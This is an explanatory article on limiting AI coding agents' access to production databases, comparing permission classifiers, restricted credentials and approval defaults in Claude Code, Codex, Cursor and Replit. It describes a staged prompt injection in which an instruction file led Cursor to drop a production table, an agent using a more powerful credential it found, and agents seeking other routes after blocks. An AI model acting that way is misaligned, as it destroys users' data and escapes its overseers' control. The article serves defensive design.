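Very few database actions should need a person's approval. If an agent can't reset the production database, it never needs to ask for permission to do so, and it can reset a test copy without asking. A permission classifier can review most of the remaining actions, though it can't always determine which database a command will reach. The rare changes that permanently remove customers' data for a legitimate reason should need a person's approval, because they can depend on facts that aren't available to any tool.

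### Remove access the agent doesn't need

Suppose the web shop gives its agent a read-only account on the production database. If the agent runs `prisma migrate reset --force` against production, the database rejects the command without anyone having to step in. In PostgreSQL, only the table's owner, the schema's owner, or an administrator can drop a table, and the read-only account is none of these. The agent can still look up why an order has the wrong total.

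The delivery-note column still has to reach production. The agent can write the migration and test it on a copy where it has full rights. A deployment program that holds the write credential can apply the migration after a person approves it. The developer makes one decision about a finished change instead of a dozen about separate commands.

Tianzhou would keep the production credential away from the agent, behind a layer that reads each SQL statement and rejects any DROP, TRUNCATE or DELETE without a WHERE clause. A sandbox on the developer's computer can't do this because it can detect only a network connection to the database. Tianzhou's company sells such a layer, but the point about sandboxes is right. However, a rule based on a statement's form misses many destructive changes. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0` has a WHERE clause and would normally remove every order, and an UPDATE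 could blank out every delivery address.

Giving an agent a credential with limited permissions also doesn't help if it can find a more powerful one, as it did at PocketOS. Teams have to remove old passwords from project folders and limit what each token can do. Hosting services often offer deletion protection, which blocks deletion of a whole database until someone turns it off. This protection doesn't stop a DELETE or DROP inside the database, and it does little if the agent's token can turn it off.

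*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a staged demonstration in which Cursor dropped a production table of insurance claims. The agent had loaded a small instruction file to help it close a ticket, and the file contained an instruction to drop the table. The database accepted the command because the agent's credentials were valid. Migdal, writing for a security vendor, concludes that teams need software that assesses the intent behind each action and sometimes asks a person. That may be true, but the demonstration supports a simpler remedy at least as well, which is to deny ticket-closing agents permission to drop tables, since they rarely need it.

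### Make mistakes easy to undo

Some agents do need to change production data. Suppose the web shop's agent clears test orders every week. It could mark each order with a deletion time instead of deleting it, and the shop could hide marked orders and permanently remove them after 30 days. PostgreSQL can limit an account to updating a single column, so the agent could mark orders without being able to delete them or change their contents. A migration can similarly rename an unwanted table and leave it in place for a month. If a forgotten report still uses the table, the report will break while the data still exists.

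Whether a prompt is worth sending depends on how long the mistake would take to undo. A prompt takes 30 seconds to answer. At a 17% catch rate, asking about a command with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a 100-hour loss saves an expected 61 seconds. If the mistake would take only one hour to undo, asking saves an expected 0.6 seconds, so a notification afterwards is enough.

Backups are safest in a separate account, with a credential that can add them but not remove them.

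Some of an agent's actions can't be fully undone. If an agent sets the wrong price and customers place orders at that price, restoring the old price doesn't undo the orders. A backup also can't retrieve personal data that the agent has sent to someone else.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an action

Classifiers are most useful for actions that an agent has the access to carry out but that would be hard to undo. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order in which auto mode handles each action:

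1. The user's own rules apply. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule forces a prompt and an allow rule lets it through. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code.
2. Reads and edits to files in the project folder mostly go ahead without review.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and therefore most database commands.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for another way.

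In Claude Code's own requests, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

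The check first runs a fast filter that flags anything that might be dangerous, then a slower step that reconsiders only what the filter flagged. In Anthropic's March tests, the slower step cut the share of ordinary calls blocked by mistake from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

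Auto mode's default list of blocked actions includes production migrations, `terraform destroy`, commands with a flag that turns off a safety check, and deleting a stateful resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The list covers the command that erased Grigorev's course data. Users can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, which normally permits one action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

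After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the user approves the blocked action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these thresholds. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with other work.

### Should a block become a prompt?

Suppose again that 20 of an agent's 10,000 requests are dangerous. If a classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest, it blocks about 18 dangerous requests and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 58 instead of all 10,000, nearly a third of the prompts they saw would deserve a refusal, so they might well check each one carefully.

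A block on a destructive command should normally be final for the agent, which can then look for a safer method. Anthropic's testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. At that rate, a person asked to review the 18 dangerous requests it blocked would let through about 15, in addition to the 2 it missed.

The three-block rule is an exception to this, and it can interrupt a developer who has moved on to other work. Suppose the classifier blocks the web-shop agent's reset, then a forced schema change, then a DROP through a database client. The developer, by now reviewing the mobile app, gets a prompt to approve the agent's next action. The prompt should list the three blocked attempts, since they are the best evidence that something has gone wrong.

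### What the classifier doesn't know about the reset

The reset command doesn't name a database. The settings file and the drift message do, but Claude Code leaves them out of its requests to the classifier. The classifier therefore has much the same problem as a developer who sees only the command on their phone. According to Anthropic, the classifier treats any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive by default, but this command contains no host. The classifier may still block the reset because of the `--force` flag, but then it may also block a harmless reset of a test copy. Anthropic hasn't published results for this case.

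A team can reduce the problem with a hook, a small program that runs before or after a tool call. The hook can attach a note to a result, such as the address of the database that an earlier command reached, and pass it to the classifier. Claude Code already runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted changes, and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. Looking up the database address before a reset would be the equivalent check for databases.

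The team can also write an ask rule for resets, but these rules match how a command begins. Anthropic warns that a rule for `git push` misses `git -C <dir> push`, and an ask rule could presumably also miss a reset inside a project script. A hook that inspects the whole command is stricter, and a database account without the right to drop tables can't drop them however the command is worded.

Auto mode makes rules stated in chat somewhat more useful than they were for Lemkin. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message and the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

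### Current defaults in four products

Auto mode went from an experiment to the usual default within a year. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get notice before their organisations switched. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default on every plan for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. Administrators can turn it off.

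Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on restricting access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can change files in the project folder but can't use the network, so it has to ask the user before reaching a remote production database. A team can send these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead, which doesn't change the sandbox's limits, according to *Auto-review*. OpenAI sensibly separates the two agents because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. OpenAI's own settings, shown in *Running Codex safely*, turn the reviewer on and require the sandbox.

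Cursor combines both methods. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026. This mode runs pre-approved commands immediately, sandboxes other shell commands if it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Cursor's can open files on the user's machine, so it could in principle find the production address in the settings file. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent whose judgment is in doubt decides whether the command still makes sense and, if so, Cursor asks the user. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval.

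Replit, according to its documentation, keeps its agent on a development copy, and the user publishes structural changes to production.

| Product | What runs without review | Who decides on riskier actions | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most reads, and edits in the project folder | Classifier | An ask rule applies, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
| Codex | Work inside the sandbox, without network access | User | The agent needs to leave the sandbox or use the network |
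| Cursor | Pre-approved commands and sandboxed shell commands | Classifier | The agent persists after a block |
| Replit | Work on the development database | User | The user publishes the app |

For the web shop's reset, Codex and Replit have the safer defaults, because each puts a barrier between the agent and production that doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous command. A developer can weaken Codex's barrier by enabling network access for another purpose, such as installing packages.

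Settings can also change by accident. In the bug report *Run mode not respected*, one Cursor user reports that accepting a single command, with the Auto-review box already ticked, changed the run mode for everything that followed. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar effect as normal behaviour. Its agent asks before it runs SQL, but approving a tool once typically allows that tool for the rest of the chat, so someone who approves a harmless query may also have approved a later deletion.

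### Did auto mode reduce harm in real sessions?

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work. Production-level or worse harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored harm from 0 to 10, and the rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Nobody assigned these sessions to a mode at random, and auto mode was still a preview that people chose to try. Differences in the work they did could explain the whole gap. Suppose both modes are equally safe, and serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production and 1% of the others. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions touch production, the overall rates are:

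```
Manual:     0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 1% = 6.3%
Auto mode:  0.16 × 10% + 0.84 × 1% = 2.4%
```

These shares are invented, and the real ones may be much closer together. But the example reproduces Anthropic's result even though its modes are equally safe.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because of attempts that the classifier then blocked, the percentage for auto mode falls even if the number of harmful sessions doesn't. And some manual sessions may have had broad allow rules that let the harmful command run without anyone being asked.

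Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that manual approval was more than twice as likely as auto mode to result in unrequested harm. But the figure compares two groups of flagged sessions, so it doesn't establish the general risk of manual approval. The difference is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the tester study, where people and the classifier judged the same commands.

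### Classifiers, database limits or people?

The best argument for replacing most approval prompts with a classifier is that people don't read most of them. A classifier doesn't get tired, and it can improve. In a test with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of simulated attacks before changes and 7% afterwards. The block rate at Gusto is weaker evidence. About 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 calls would have about a 10% chance of a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

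Willison agrees that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but he is more interested in keeping agents away from data and tools that can cause harm. That seems the right priority for databases, because a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands will eventually miss one, while removing an account's permission to drop tables blocks every attempt. But permissions can't distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one when the same account has to be able to do both.

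A person may know of a reason to keep data that nobody has mentioned to the agent. The web shop's developer, for example, might know that the old gift messages are evidence in a dispute with a customer. A classifier that receives only the conversation and the commands cannot find that out, which is a good reason to ask a person even about a deletion that looks routine.

Accountability is a weaker reason to require approval. Vorwerck quotes the Gusto engineer who checks production work by hand: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is also true in auto mode, since the engineer chose to use it. When someone approves a change by reflex, the log records their name even though they made no decision. Requiring approval makes people accountable in a useful sense only if they have the time and information to refuse.

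Anthropic says the change is arguably a regression for someone who already checks every action carefully. It also advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, which is easier if the other methods have already removed nearly all the prompts.

### Allow, block or ask in the web shop

In the table below, "block" means the agent can't take the action even with approval. A person who needs to take it can use their own credential.

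| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read production's table structure or count its orders, using a read-only account | Allow | The account can't change anything. It should have no access to personal details the task doesn't need. |
| Write the delivery-note migration and run it on a test copy | Allow | Version control keeps the old code, and the copy is replaceable. |
| Reset a temporary database that the agent created | Allow | There is nothing to lose, and a prompt would encourage reflexive approval. |
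| Mark test orders as deleted, with 30 days to restore them | Allow and notify | The team can reverse a mistake, provided somebody reads the notification. |
| Run `migrate dev` or `migrate reset` on production | Block | Prisma rules out both in production, and `migrate deploy` can add the column. |
| Run a destructive command on a database that the team hasn't identified | Block | It may be production, and the agent can create a test copy instead. |
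| Use a credential found in an unrelated file | Block | The team didn't give the agent that access for this task. |
| Delete the production volume or its backups | Block | This could remove both the data and the means of recovering it. |
| Apply the tested delivery-note migration to production | Ask | It shouldn't delete data, but it could break the live shop, and one prompt per release is manageable. |
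| Permanently delete the 214 test orders | Ask | The request may be legitimate, but some orders may no longer be tests. The approval should cover only the listed orders. |
| Drop the old gift-message column | Ask | Only a person may know that the business still needs the messages. |
| Delete old logs while a full disk has taken the shop offline | Ask immediately | Waiting is expensive, but the agent may have chosen the wrong table. |
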